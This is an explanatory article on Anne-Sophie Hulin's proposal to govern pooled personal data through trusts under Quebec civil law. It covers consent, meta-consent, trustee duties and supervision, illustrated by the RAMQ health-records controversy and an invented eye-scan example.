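# Anne-Sophie Hulin on collective data governance and responsible AI

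## Why does Hulin argue that responsible AI needs collective data governance?

Anne-Sophie Hulin is a French-Canadian scholar of private and comparative law who studies the rules for holding and sharing data. Her main proposal is that organisations that pool personal data, for instance to train an AI system, should place the rights over those data in a trust, where an accountable third party administers them for a stated purpose. This is a form of collective data governance because one body makes decisions for the whole pool that each person would otherwise have to make alone. Hulin links it to responsible AI, a loose term for AI whose makers and users respect people's rights and answer for the results.

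Before she turned to data, Hulin compared how private law in France, the United States and Quebec supports philanthropy for art museums, in a doctorate she finished at Panthéon-Assas University in Paris in 2019. That work led to her interest in private-law institutions that serve the general interest, according to *Anne-Sophie Hulin*, a profile by the University of Ottawa's AI research chair. From March 2021 to May 2022, according to her curriculum vitae, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI institute ANITI in Toulouse and at Ottawa, studying what data trusts could contribute to responsible AI. She became an assistant professor at the Université de Sherbrooke in June 2022, held a research chair on social justice and AI until 2024, and moved on secondment to a three-year post at Aix-Marseille University in February 2026.

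### Two meanings of "data trust"

A trust is a legal way to manage rights in something for someone else's benefit. Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts*, a white paper from a December 2018 workshop, explains the three roles in the common-law trust, which is used in England and most of Canada. The settlor puts the thing into the trust and sets the terms. The trustee manages it and owes duties of loyalty, prudence and diligence. The beneficiary is the person, or identifiable group, for whom the trustee acts. If patients put their medical records in trust for their own benefit, they are both settlors and beneficiaries, and the trustee is the organisation that decides which laboratory may use the records. If a patient alleges harm, the trustee has to show that it acted in the patients' interests.

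Hulin (2021), in *De la fiducie de données en droit civil québécois*, credits the idea of a data trust to the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who argued in 2004 that people shopping online do not give free and informed consent and that trust law could restore their confidence. Nobody took up the proposal until 2016, when Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, revived it. He complained more broadly that a few companies captured the value of the data market, that others could not get data at all, and that the people the data came from received no share and had lost control. In his version, those people would set up the trust, and the trustees would make sure that anyone using the data followed the trust's conditions.

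The term "data trust" then came to cover more than legal trusts. In a 2017 report for the British government, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts, by which they meant a repeatable framework for sharing data fairly and safely, "not a legal entity or institution". The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded in 2018 that trust law was a poor fit. A data pool usually serves a purpose rather than particular people, and the common law mostly refuses trusts for a purpose unless it is charitable, because they have no beneficiary to hold the trustee to the terms. So people began to use the name for any arrangement in which an independent third party decides who gets the data, for what and for how long, including cooperatives, commons and ordinary contracts.

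The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, kept closer to the original idea of a data trust. Its project announcement, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, describes people pooling resources under an independent trustee with strong fiduciary duties to act in the members' interests. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the UK AI Council suggested that "data trust" should again mean a trust in law, and that the wider range of arrangements should be called "data stewardship".

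Hulin always uses "trust" in the legal sense, as defined in Quebec's civil code, which allows a trust to exist for a purpose without any beneficiary. The distinction matters in practice because a promoter can call something a trust without taking on any of a trust's legal duties. When Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a sensor-filled district in Toronto, it offered a "civic data trust" to look after the data. Critics objected that the trustees would not be independent enough of the company.

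### From individual consent to a common trustee

Hulin's starting point is that data are the raw material of AI and determine what a system can do and how well. New products come from accumulating and circulating data, so she wants sharing to continue, but in a way that people would find acceptable and that respects their rights.

Quebec privacy law tries to secure this through consent. With some exceptions, an organisation needs a person's agreement before it collects, uses or passes on information about her. Hulin accepts the principle but concludes that, in practice, consent is neither truly free nor truly informed, although the law requires both. Data flows are now too large and unpredictable to follow, digital companies collect data almost by default, and their terms are hard to understand. Anyone who refuses the terms loses the service, and some of these services are hard to live without.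 Element AI and Nesta add that companies often do not know, when they collect data, everything they will later do with it. People therefore cannot learn all the uses from reading the policy.

Hulin cites an estimate that an average person would need 244 hours to read the privacy policies of every website they visit in a year, or about forty minutes a day. She takes the figure from the white paper, which took it from a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor. Hulin's footnote attaches the number to a reader with a postgraduate degree, but in the white paper the degree belongs to a separate finding, that roughly 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies' policies take a postgraduate education to understand. The estimate is old and covers only reading time, and someone who read every policy would still have no way to negotiate the terms.

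Clearer policies and real alternatives might fix some of this, but they would not address Hulin's other point, that the law treats people individually while the data economy depends on data from many people. One person's data have almost no value until a company aggregates them with other people's, and harm can arise in the same way. Hulin cites a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel combined people's Facebook Likes to infer traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and religion. A model trained on users who disclosed both their Likes and their religion can guess the religion of a user who disclosed only her Likes, even if she refused every request for sensitive information.

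If both the value and the risk of data lie in the pool, someone should be responsible for that pool. Hulin wants an administrator with a fixed mission, independent of the companies that want the data and personally liable for misuse, who can use everyone's combined data as bargaining power. She intends this to reinforce privacy statutes, not replace them. Quebec was rewriting its own statutes while she wrote, and she judged that the reform of September 2021 did not radically change her argument.

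This last step is weaker than the ones before it. Individuals cannot manage a pool of data one by one, so some decisions have to be collective, but a legislature can make them too. Element AI and Nesta mention the option of making certain uses of data illegal, so that nobody can consent to them. A ban needs no trustee, and it protects people who have never heard of data trusts. It helps much less in the situation that interests Hulin most, where sharing data would do good on the right terms and someone has to judge each request.

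### Why not let people own their data?

Another remedy would leave the individual in charge. If people owned their data, the thought goes, they could refuse access or charge for it.

Hulin's first objection to data ownership is that ownership is exclusive while data are non-rival, so a hospital, an insurer and a laboratory can all use the same record without using it up. This alone does not prove much, because copyright and patents already give exclusive rights over things that many people can use at once. The economic objections are harder to answer. A single record is worth almost nothing, and its owner would have no bargaining power when facing the platform alone. Owners could appoint a shared agent, as songwriters do with collecting societies, but that would already be collective governance, and it is unclear what ownership would add. Element AI and Nesta report a related view from Lawrence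 and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, who think that owning data would confer at most something like water rights, leaving open who manages access and use.

Hulin also thinks that ownership is the wrong way to describe personal data. Civil lawyers distinguish a person's assets from her personal rights, such as privacy, which are not for sale. Personal data resemble these rights. Hulin quotes the French jurist Judith Rochfeld, who says that people defending their data are protecting their freedom and identity, not merely something of economic value.

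Hulin's own proposal comes close to data ownership. A trust has to hold property, so she accepts what she calls a partial "patrimonialisation" of personal data. The person keeps their rights, but the exercise of certain rights, such as permitting a transfer or demanding erasure, may acquire a money value and pass to the trustee. She concedes that this premise is debatable, but defends it by its aim and by the fact that companies already trade in personal data, however the law classifies it. Someone who rejects data ownership because no part of a person should enter the market may well find the distinction between a right and its exercise too fine.

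### The health insurance records

A political row in the summer of 2020 gave Hulin a concrete case. The Régie de l'assurance maladie du Québec, or RAMQ, runs the province's public health insurance and holds medical data on its population. That August the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, let slip before a parliamentary committee that he hoped to use these data to attract drug companies. IEDM's *Efficient sharing of data saves lives*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank in Montreal, quotes him as wanting them to "come and play in our flower beds". *QS réclame une commission parlementaire* (2020), a press release from the opposition party Québec solidaire, called it a secret plan to sell medical records and demanded public hearings. The province's medical archivists backed the demand; AGISQ's *Partage des données médicales* asked what would become of patients' consent and the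 public interest. On 1 September Hulin and Antoine Cossé responded in the newspaper *Le Devoir* with an article whose title called for a data trust at the RAMQ.

The case closely fits Hulin's argument because Quebec residents can hardly decline public health insurance. Their dealings with the RAMQ were therefore never the free choice that consent requires, and they had no reason to expect that drug companies would one day see the data. The whole population's files would be much more useful to those companies than any one resident's file, which would be of little use alone. In *La gouvernance des données en droit civil québécois*, Hulin asked in 2022 how to keep collective uses of data, which often have public-interest aims, from leading to more violations of people's rights and more distrust.

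The think tank drew nearly the opposite lesson. It found the minister's remark tactless but his idea basically right, because Israel had shared health data early in the pandemic and European regulators were moving to allow the sharing of de-identified data. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since a trust is also a way to share data. They differ on safeguards. Removing names protects people from being identified, but it does not determine which companies get access or what Quebecers receive in return.

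The hearings did not take place then. The governing party blocked them in September, according to Québec solidaire's *Vente des données de la RAMQ* (2020). The provincial ethics commission examined private access instead, and its opinion, *Mériter et renforcer la confiance des citoyens* (Cliche, Nantel and Pelletier, 2022), called for transparent and responsible governance of health data. *La gouvernance des données dans le domaine de la santé* (McAdams-Roy, Després and Déziel, 2021) had already raised the question of a data trust for health data in Quebec. The government took another route, with an order (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2022) on the RAMQ information that the province's statistics institute may use and pass on to researchers attached to public bodies. Like a trust, this arrangement puts a third party between the records and those who want them, but the third party is a public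 agency acting under a statute. The RAMQ affair is therefore good evidence that such records need a gatekeeper, but much weaker evidence that it has to be a trustee.

### From governed data to responsible AI

In April 2021, the month the European Commission proposed its AI Act, Hulin published a post whose title called the legal regulation of data governance a "condition sine qua non" for regulating AI under the proposal. Her 2023 chapter is titled "AI Data Governance or the Advent of a New Normative Era in Digital Law". In the 2021 article, she defines data governance as the practices by which an organisation keeps its data available, usable, intact and secure. An organisation can treat these practices as an internal matter, but the AI Act made some of them legal duties. Under Article 10 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from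 and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They must also check for biases and ensure that the data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

So the titles describe a real change in the law. But a *sine qua non* is only a necessary condition, and the Act does not treat data governance as sufficient. It has separate articles on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These duties overlap with data governance. Hub France IA's *Feuillet Gouvernance des données* (2025), a guidance sheet, says data governance should help identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with the risk and quality systems contributing. *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, an article in a Quebec intellectual property journal, describes the Act and Canada's draft AI law more broadly, as governance duties that draw on the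 principles of responsible AI. Hulin has not relied on data rules alone. In September 2023, she and Céline Castets-Renard, who had supervised her postdoctoral work, published a magazine article whose title said the time for an AI law had come.

Data governance can address problems with the origin, quality and lawful use of data. If a hospital wants a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, whoever governs the data can check that the records came from a lawful source and that the patients' terms allow this use. They can also notice that the records come almost entirely from city hospitals, or that one clinic miscoded its diagnoses, and have these problems corrected before training starts.

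A model can still cause harm when its training data is well governed. It may fail on a kind of patient that no record describes, and nurses may follow its ranking when they should overrule it. An insurer might use an accurate model, trained on impeccable data, to turn away sick people. Withdrawing a record from the pool also doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it. Somebody has to test the system and monitor it in use, and a data trustee has no special competence for that.

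A trustee can still have some influence over how a model is deployed by attaching conditions to data access, for example that no insurer may use the resulting model. The extent of that influence depends on whether the developer can get suitable data elsewhere. A company that wants the medical history of a whole province has to deal with whoever controls the RAMQ's records, but a company that trains a chatbot on text from the open web may never need a trustee's permission.

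## How would a Quebec data trust limit what data may be used for?

In a Quebec data trust, the trustee would grant or refuse requests to use the data based on the purpose that the settlor wrote into the founding document, the trust deed. Hulin worked out how this might apply to data in her 2021 article in the *McGill Law Journal*, whose subtitle describes it as an exploratory study of a tool still under construction.

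### Property that belongs to nobody

In Quebec civil law, every person has a patrimony, which is all her property and debts. Article 2 of the *Civil Code* of the Assemblée nationale du Québec (1991) also allows a patrimony to be devoted to a purpose, but only where the law provides for it. According to Hulin, the trust is the only such case in the code. Under article 1260, the settlor transfers property from her own patrimony to a new one devoted to a particular purpose, and a trustee agrees to hold and administer it. Under article 1261, neither the settlor, the trustee nor any beneficiary has a real right (a direct right such as ownership) in that property. If a clinic puts its rights over patients' records into a trust, it gives up those rights, and the trustee doesn't become their owner.

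Because of this separation, the law firm Lavery explains, trust property cannot be taken to pay the debts of the settlor, the trustee or the beneficiary, except in cases such as fraud on creditors. If the clinic went bankrupt, its creditors could not normally seize the rights over the records and sell them.

Article 1278 gives the trustee exclusive control of the trust's property and lets him take any measure that serves the trust's purpose. Unlike an owner, he exceeds his powers if he uses the property for anything else, however good his reasons. The people involved cannot end the trust simply because they have changed their minds. Under article 1296, it ends when it achieves its purpose or when a court finds that it cannot. Even an empty trust survives until a court makes that finding. The founders can therefore start with money, which the trust needs anyway for its running costs, and add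 rights over data later.

McGill University's private-law dictionary contrasts the common-law trust, in which trustee and beneficiary each hold a title to the property, with Quebec's, in which the property forms a separate patrimony. The common law usually refuses trusts without a beneficiary. Hulin lists the exceptions as trusts for the upkeep of graves or the care of an animal, trusts allowed by particular statutes, and charitable trusts, which a public commission supervises in England. A trust that pools scans for medical research might count as charitable, but one that pools them to improve a company's product probably would not. Quebec allows trusts for either purpose, but that leaves open who would hold the trustee to it.

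The code has three kinds of trust. Hulin sets aside the personal trust of article 1267, which is essentially a way to make a gift to family or friends. A social trust, under article 1270, serves a purpose of general interest, such as science or education, and cannot have profit as its essential object. She thinks this kind suits health data, city data and research. A private trust, under articles 1268 and 1269, covers other purposes, including profitable ones. A company could use one to make its handling of customers' data transparent, or a trust could charge for access to data and pass money to the data subjects.

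Neither form is stricter by nature, because the limit depends on how the founders word the purpose. Both can also last forever under article 1273, but Hulin advises against perpetual data trusts because a purpose can go out of date and is hard to change, and because a perpetual trust must not become a way to use personal information indefinitely.

### Matching the trust's purpose to the consent

Privacy law limits use in a similar way. An organisation must say why it wants personal information, people consent to that use, and the organisation may not use the information for anything else unless they agree or the law allows it. Hulin's central observation is that trust law and privacy law both depend on a purpose fixed in advance. If the trust's purpose matches the one people consented to, that purpose limits the powers of an independent trustee, whereas without a trust the company would interpret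 its own promise.

The match only works when the trust's purpose is precise. Hulin concludes that protecting people's privacy would not be a specific enough purpose, because section 14 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act requires consent to specific purposes. Such a purpose would also give the trustee little guidance. An insurer and a cancer laboratory could both promise to keep the data secure, and the trustee would have no basis in the deed for treating them differently. Hulin wants each deed to name the type of data and the intended uses.

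For that reason she says there can be no standard model of a data trust, and she admits that drafting each one separately may be difficult in practice. According to her curriculum vitae (Hulin, 2026), she later contributed to a 2024 template for a data trust deed at TIESS, a Quebec organisation that supports the social economy. A template can supply the clauses every trust needs, but the founders still have to write the purpose, which is the hardest part.

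### Is there any property to put in trust?

The most serious legal objection is that personal information may not be property that a trust can hold, however the trust is drafted. Lavery defines the property a trust needs as patrimonial rights, roughly those with a monetary value, whereas personal information falls under the right to privacy, which article 3 of the code declares inalienable. On this view, neither the clinic nor the patient has anything to transfer. Hulin accepts that, unless this objection can be answered, data trusts could hold only non-personal data and would lose much of their interest.

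Hulin answers by distinguishing a right from its exercise. She points out that civil law already separates the use of a thing from its ownership. She also draws an analogy with privacy, which is a personality right. If a newspaper violates someone's privacy and the victim then dies, the heirs inherit the claim for damages but not the right to privacy. Finally, she cites the jurist Adrian Popovici, who argued that someone who puts a money value on a personality right is exercising it, not giving it up.

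The analogy with damages is weak evidence that a living person can hand over the power to permit future uses, because the heirs inherit a debt that arose from past harm. A better comparison is a model who lets a company use her photograph in an advertisement. She keeps the right to her image, and the company gets something of commercial value. But she knows what the advertisement is, while a trustee would decide on requests that nobody has made yet. The more discretion the trustee has, the harder it is to argue that the person is still exercising her own right. Hulin's reply is therefore most convincing when the purpose is narrow and people can leave. She cites no judgment in which a Quebec court accepted the distinction for personal data, so the founders of a trust would be taking a legal risk.

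Hulin cites an argument by the jurist Madeleine Cantin Cumyn that may offer a way round the problem. Cantin Cumyn argued that the code's rules on administering other people's property could also govern powers over their personality rights. An administrator would then have strict duties without anyone having to treat the data as property. Hulin expects some readers to see those rules as the main attraction of a trust, and she answers that a trust also adds a closed framework with a fixed purpose. That is true, but the framework is the part of a trust that requires property.

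### One consent for many uses

Hulin calls her way of obtaining permission meta-consent. When people join the trust, they learn which data it will hold, for what purposes and on what conditions, and they consent to that framework once. The trustee then examines each later request and consents on their behalf if it fits the framework. The term comes from Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who used it in 2015 for a more flexible arrangement in which each person chooses how researchers should ask for their consent in future. In Hulin's version, everyone in the trust accepts the same framework.

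Hulin acknowledges that this control is indirect, but she thinks it could be more effective than present practice, because the trustee's job is to apply the framework, and people can ask him about the uses he has allowed or object to them. She put it more strongly in her 2022 article, writing that the trustee's mission "ultimately restores" people's control. Restoring control depends on people understanding the framework they accept. One framework is easier to read than dozens of privacy policies, but the trust does not remove the weakness she found in individual consent.

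Hulin herself raises two further difficulties, both in footnotes. The first is that meta-consent conflicts with the privacy reform that was still Bill 64 when she wrote and is now in force as Law 25. *New Consent Requirements* (2024), a summary by the law firm Dentons, explains that organisations must request consent for each purpose and that consent lasts only as long as that purpose requires. An organisation generally needs express consent to use sensitive information for a secondary purpose. The privacy regulator's guidelines, in an English version from the law firm Gowling WLG, call for purposes to be as precise as possible.

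The conflict may be smaller than Hulin's footnote suggests. The act requires consent to each purpose, not to each project, so several laboratories could plausibly work under one consent if the deed has one precise purpose. If the deed has three purposes, people could accept or refuse each separately. The act does rule out a single consent to everything the trustee might later find worthwhile. Meta-consent is still possible in this narrower form, but it loses much of its appeal for AI, because developers often think of new uses after they have collected the data.

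Medical data also fall under different rules depending on who holds them. Section 3 of the private-sector act, Légis Québec's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993), excludes health information held by health and social services bodies, which a separate statute covers. The regulator's draft consent guidelines, CAI (2023), do not apply to the health sector. Pierre-Luc Déziel, in slides for the Montreal children's hospital CHU Sainte-Justine (2026), presents consent and limits on use as basic rules of the health statute too. He adds that the conditions of access vary with who requests the data and why.

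Quebec law also allows some research without consent. Under Université Laval's guidance to its staff, for example, the university may use personal information that is necessary for research once the direct identifiers have been removed and its privacy office has approved. The guidance does not cover uses intended to lead to a decision about a person. Exceptions like this ease the conflict between meta-consent and Law 25, but they also let some researchers get the data they need without a trust.

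The second difficulty is withdrawal. Hulin insists that people must be able to leave the trust, because irrevocable consent would contradict privacy law and would mean they had given their information away for good. Her answer to the property objection depends on this right to withdraw. But she concedes that the right makes the pool of data unstable, and the trust's bargaining power comes from the pool's size. Those who leave may also differ from those who stay, so even a modest number of withdrawals could make the remaining data less representative.

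Hulin does not say what withdrawal would mean for a model already trained on someone's record. A deed could partly address this by requiring developers to list the records used to train each version of a model, delete the records of people who withdraw, and train the next version without them. The old version would still retain what it learned from those records, and people should know that before they consent.

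### An invented example: the eye scans

Suppose a group of eye clinics puts its rights over 50,000 retinal scans into a social trust. The purpose set out in the deed is to develop and test software that detects diabetic eye disease. The patients have expressly consented to this and may withdraw. This example, including the three requests that follow, is imaginary.

A hospital asks for scans of patients over 75 to check whether the software misses more cases in that group. Testing the software is part of the trust's purpose, so the trustee can agree without asking the patients again, but he should release only the scans needed for the test, with names removed. If the hospital also wanted to identify untreated patients and call them in, he would have to refuse that part. It may be good medicine, but neither the deed nor the consent covers care for individuals.

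An insurer wants to use the scans to predict which applicants will fall ill and to set their premiums. The trustee must refuse, whatever the insurer offers to pay. Privacy law also forbids this use, because the patients did not consent to it and a research exception would not cover decisions about individual applicants.

If the insurer returned with signed consents from 5,000 patients to whom it had promised a discount, privacy law might then permit the use, but the trustee would still have no power to release the scans, because a patient's consent doesn't change the deed. The trust therefore protects the pooled scans in a way that privacy law alone would not. But each patient could still obtain a copy of her own scan and give it to the insurer, and the trust can't protect her from pressure to do so.

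A cancer laboratory wants to look for early signs of eye tumours in the same scans. Most people would probably want the trustee to agree, but he has to refuse because the trust's purpose is limited to diabetic eye disease. He has to refuse even if a research exception in privacy law would allow the study. A court could not easily change the purpose, because the diabetes project is going well and Article 1294 lets a court give a social trust a closely related new purpose only when the original one no longer works, for instance because it has become impossible or too onerous. The laboratory could invite the patients to join a second trust for cancer research, but this would take time and money and would probably attract only some of them.

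The founders could have avoided this by writing "eye disease" or even "medical research" in the deed, but if they kept broadening the purpose, it would eventually be too vague for valid consent. They have to choose the wording before they know who will ask for the data.

The provincial ethics commission examined a comparable case in its opinion on health data, CEST (2022), involving a young Quebec company that builds decision-support software from medical images. It considered conflicts of interest, risks and benefits, and the public interest. Under those criteria, the cancer laboratory would have a much better chance of approval than it has under the deed.

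### From a fixed purpose to the general interest

Hulin's more recent work gives more weight to uses like the cancer laboratory's. In February 2024 she closed her research chair with a conference in Paris on data, AI and the general interest. She directed the proceedings, Burgun, Combes and colleagues' *Between Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and wrote the foreword. The volume discusses data altruism, a concept from the EU's Data Governance Act. Hulin describes it as voluntarily sharing data for purposes that benefit society, without seeking personal profit. In the same volume, the lawyer Grimaud Valat gives the example of navigation apps, whose publishers have precise data on how people move through a city. The publishers use it to route drivers around traffic jams, but the public bodies that could redesign the roads cannot get it.

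Hulin sees data altruism as a way for people to take control of the secondary use of their data, but she doubts that it can work yet. People cannot donate data they don't possess or control, so they first need an effective right to portability, which would let them obtain their data from a company and take it elsewhere. A social trust could receive such donations, and donors would know from its purpose what they were supporting, but it would not help them get their data from the company.

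In 2025 she published a longer article, "De la fonction sociale des renseignements personnels", on the social function of personal information. She argues that personal information is no longer only a matter of individual rights, because research increasingly uses it to serve the general interest, and that privacy protection and secondary use have become complementary. She adds that this raises expectations of trust and social acceptability that the law does not yet fully reflect.

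Wider secondary use is hard to reconcile with the purpose rule. In the 2021 article, a use is legitimate because it fits a purpose that people accepted beforehand, whereas an appeal to the general interest can make a use legitimate because it is worthwhile. The cancer laboratory's use is worthwhile but doesn't fit a purpose accepted beforehand. Hulin says in the foreword that the general interest is complex to determine. As the stated purpose of a trust, it would be hardly more specific than the protection of privacy, a purpose she had rejected.

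The strain on purpose limitation is manageable when donors choose a particular field of research. It is also manageable when a legislature defines a research exception and attaches conditions to it, since purpose limitation has always allowed uses that the law permits. But if trustees could approve any use they judged to be in the general interest, the purpose would no longer limit them much.

*Open Licensing and Data Trust for Personal and Non-Personal Data* (Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay, 2025), a proposal from Geneva, would have communities share data under open licences that can restrict who may use it, with data trusts governing and monitoring reuse. The model covers copyrighted, personal and technical data together. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), which reports a discussion of an earlier version, describes the model as a standardised approach to licensing. Hulin instead wants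 a separate deed for each case, which allows terms that fit the case more closely but makes every trust slower to set up.

The licences also cover what happens after the data leave the pool. In that discussion, Yaniv Benhamou argued that the licence could carry over to an AI model trained on the data, much as some open-source licences carry over to software built on the original code. Hulin's trustee could attach such a licence when granting access, which would partly fill the gap she leaves on trained models. The licence would bind a developer who accepted its terms. Against a developer who got the data elsewhere, a copyright licence would help only if training required permission in the first place, which courts have not settled.

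## Who would represent the people in the data, and who would watch the trustee?

Whoever creates a trust writes its purpose. In the eye-scan example, the clinics wrote it, and the patients could only accept or decline. Hulin calls a data trust top-down when the organisation that collects or uses the data creates it, and bottom-up when the data subjects create it.

### Trusts from above and from below

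The case for bottom-up trusts comes mainly from Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 article, *Bottom-up data Trusts*. A company with data on millions of people has the means to study them, while each of those people lacks the time and knowledge to find out what the company is doing. European law gives people rights to see their data, have it erased in some cases and move it elsewhere, but hardly anyone uses these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for over fifteen years.

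A trustee who exercised the same rights for thousands of people would be harder to ignore. The trustee could make their data available to services that accepted the trust's terms and withdraw it from services that did not. Delacroix and Lawrence compare this to nineteenth-century land societies, which helped people without means acquire the freehold land they needed to vote.

In Delacroix and Lawrence's model, the data subjects are usually both settlors and beneficiaries, so the trustee owes them loyalty. Delacroix and Lawrence want many such trusts, some favouring medical research, others financial return or low risk, and they want people to be able to switch between them. A trust deed could also require the trustees to consult members continually, much as a cooperative does. In *Bottom-up data trusts*, a short summary of the proposal, Delacroix expects the most influence to go to trusts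 whose terms match what a large part of the population wants.

The model requires new legislation. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that European law does not yet let people hand their rights of access, erasure and portability to a third party.

Hulin thinks Quebec law would allow bottom-up trusts, since people who put their data in trust would only be exercising their own rights. In practice, though, she thinks trusts that individuals create may pool too little data to bargain with unless enough people act together. She adds that Delacroix and Lawrence were writing for the common law, but that in Quebec a trust devoted to a purpose could pursue the same ends.

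Her point about size is convincing for social media, where losing a few thousand accounts would hardly affect a platform with a billion. It is less convincing for scarce data, because a few hundred people with the same rare disease might control most of the records a researcher needs, and patients' associations already exist to organise these patients.

The argument about purpose answers only part of the case for bottom-up trusts. A hospital might write a deed that protects patients as well as they would have protected themselves. But the hospital would still have decided which uses were worthwhile, and patients could only accept or refuse the terms, as with a privacy policy.

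### A voice without a legal claim

Under the civil code, a beneficiary is someone who has a claim against the trust's property and meets the conditions in the deed. Patients whose scans help improve a diagnosis may benefit in the ordinary sense, but that does not make them beneficiaries. According to Hulin's article, they can refuse to join, ask which uses the trustee has approved, object, withdraw, or go to court as interested persons. These options give them some influence but no part in the trustee's decisions.

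Hulin's trustee is, strictly speaking, an administrator rather than a representative of the people in the data. In civil law, an administrator holds powers of his own for a particular purpose, whereas an agent acts in someone else's name. This fits awkwardly with her plan for the trustee to consent to new uses of the data on people's behalf, because he would be deciding for them while bound to serve the trust's purpose.

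The founders of a trust can add what the code leaves out, and Hulin thinks they should when the trust serves the common good. Her example of failure is the civic data trust that Sidewalk Labs proposed for its sensor-filled district in Toronto. She criticizes the trustees' lack of independence from the company and, drawing on the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, argues that the design gave citizens too little part in it.

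Sidewalk Labs abandoned the district in May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty, so the episode is weak evidence that a badly designed trust can cause a project to fail. It is better evidence that people will not accept an arrangement just because its promoter calls it a trust. A Quebec trust could have had the same faults, since the code doesn't reserve a seat for citizens. Getting members' consent would not have solved the problem either, because a pedestrian doesn't become a member by walking past a sensor.

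Hulin's recommendations for choosing a trustee reflect only part of this lesson. She leans towards a corporate trustee, which in Quebec would mean a trust company, partly for insurance reasons, though she expects it to cost more. Failing that, she recommends a group of trustees with complementary skills, including data scientists, data architects and lawyers who know privacy and trust law. In a footnote, she suggests notaries, who must advise all parties impartially and are familiar with trusts. (Quebec's chamber of notaries supported the article financially.) All the people she lists are experts. A patients' representative might have no technical skill, but could be the only trustee to ask whether the people in the data would want a particular use.

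Representation becomes harder when a community claims the rights. In July 2023, Hulin and Émilie Bélanger published a post on the blog of Hulin's research chair about personal information law and the governance of Indigenous data. Justice Canada (2022) uses "Indigenous data" for data about communities and individuals, and for data on resources, the environment and wildlife. Privacy law protects identifiable people, so it offers little to a nation whose fishing grounds a company has mapped.

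The Assembly of First Nations (2024), in a brief objecting to a federal bill on privacy and AI, invoked the sovereignty of each rights-holding First Nation and referred to a right to data sovereignty. If the right belongs to the nation, its members' individual consent cannot replace the nation's decision. A First Nation could create a trust, write its purpose and decide how to choose the trustees. But it would then have no direct right in the trust's property and could not simply take it back. A nation claiming sovereignty over its data may be unwilling to give up that much. Hulin's 2021 article treats data subjects as individuals and does not consider this case.

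### What the trustee owes

The trustee holds what civil lawyers call a legal power, which he must use for a purpose other than his own. Hulin finds his duties in the code's rules on administering other people's property, which require prudence, diligence, honesty and loyalty (articles 1308 and 1309).

In a trust without beneficiaries, the trustee owes loyalty to the purpose, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence's trustee owes it to the data subjects. Suppose most patients in the eye-scan trust dislike a company that wants to use their scans to improve its detection software. A trustee loyal to the patients might turn the company away, but one loyal to the purpose should probably say yes, and the patients who object would have to withdraw.

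Articles 1310 to 1314 deal with conflicts of interest. The trustee may not act for his own benefit, and if he is also a beneficiary, he may not favour himself over the others. He also may not use the trust's property for himself unless the beneficiary, the law or the deed allows it. Hulin warns founders about this exception because a carelessly drafted clause in the deed could defeat the trust's purpose. For example, a data-analysis firm might agree to serve as trustee only if the deed let it train its own products on the data.

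Articles 1351 to 1354 require the trustee to account regularly for his management. Hulin suggests he could also carry out regular privacy impact assessments to examine risks not covered by financial accounts. The trustee must also preserve the trust's property, which for data means cybersecurity. If he fails in his duties, a court can remove him or order him to act, and he is personally liable for his faults.

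Hulin considers these rules stricter than those for a mandate, the contract by which one person authorises another to act for her. She quotes Madeleine Cantin Cumyn, who explains that the law of mandate assumes a capable person who has chosen her agent and watches him herself. The law therefore gives that person little control beyond the right to dismiss the agent and to receive an account at the end. A mandate would work poorly for data, because people who can't follow what a company does with their data can't supervise an agent either.

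A court will enforce a trustee's duties only if somebody complains. In her 2022 article, Hulin relied on both fiduciary duties and supervision to secure responsible use of data. The code sets out the duties in detail but is much less complete on supervision.

### Who would notice a breach?

The settlor, the beneficiaries and anyone else with an interest can ask a court to intervene. Since a purpose trust usually has no beneficiaries, article 1287 also provides for supervision by persons or bodies that the law designates. Hulin finds this unsatisfactory for both kinds of trust she proposes.

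For a private trust, the task falls to the Public Curator, an official who mainly protects adults who cannot look after themselves. Hulin thinks data are too remote from that role. For a social trust, the kind she considers suitable for health data and research, the law had not designated anyone when she wrote in 2021.

Hulin considers two candidates to supervise data trusts, the province's privacy regulator and its human rights commission. The legislature would have to change their mandates, which the law defines strictly, and neither had the means to take on the work. She doubts that this will happen until there are enough data trusts to justify it. But people have less reason to join a trust that nobody supervises, so the lack of a supervisor may keep the number of trusts too low to justify one.

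Even a regulator with the right mandate might pay little attention to a small trust. According to *Can we trust trust-based data governance models*, no single public body can assess all data processing, and privacy authorities usually focus on the larger operations with the greatest potential impact.

The privacy regulator can already act when someone breaks privacy law, but it is less clear who would act if a trustee betrayed the trust's purpose without breaking that law. For example, a trustee with valid consent from the patients might approve every request from one favoured company and keep its competitors waiting.

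The settlor is then the most likely person to complain. Article 1275 lets the settlor serve as trustee, but only jointly with someone who is neither settlor nor beneficiary, and no deed can waive this rule. Hulin expects supervision to work here because the trustees would watch one another. That may be optimistic, since a consultant whom the company chose and pays could satisfy the article's wording. Toronto's critics worried about this sort of dependence.

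When the settlor and the trustee are separate, nobody inside the trust has to watch the trustee. A group of clinics that earns money or prestige from research partnerships has little reason to report a trustee who approves requests too easily. Hulin concludes that such a trustee could escape control altogether. Separating the two roles may therefore result in less supervision, even though it looks more independent.

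Data subjects have a clear interest in how the trustee uses their data and can sue if he harms them. Hulin expects an individual lawsuit to have little effect on how he runs the trust. A class action would do more, but people would first have to understand how the trust works and recognise an infringement of their rights. She calls this form of oversight hypothetical for now and concludes that a body designated by law is necessary.

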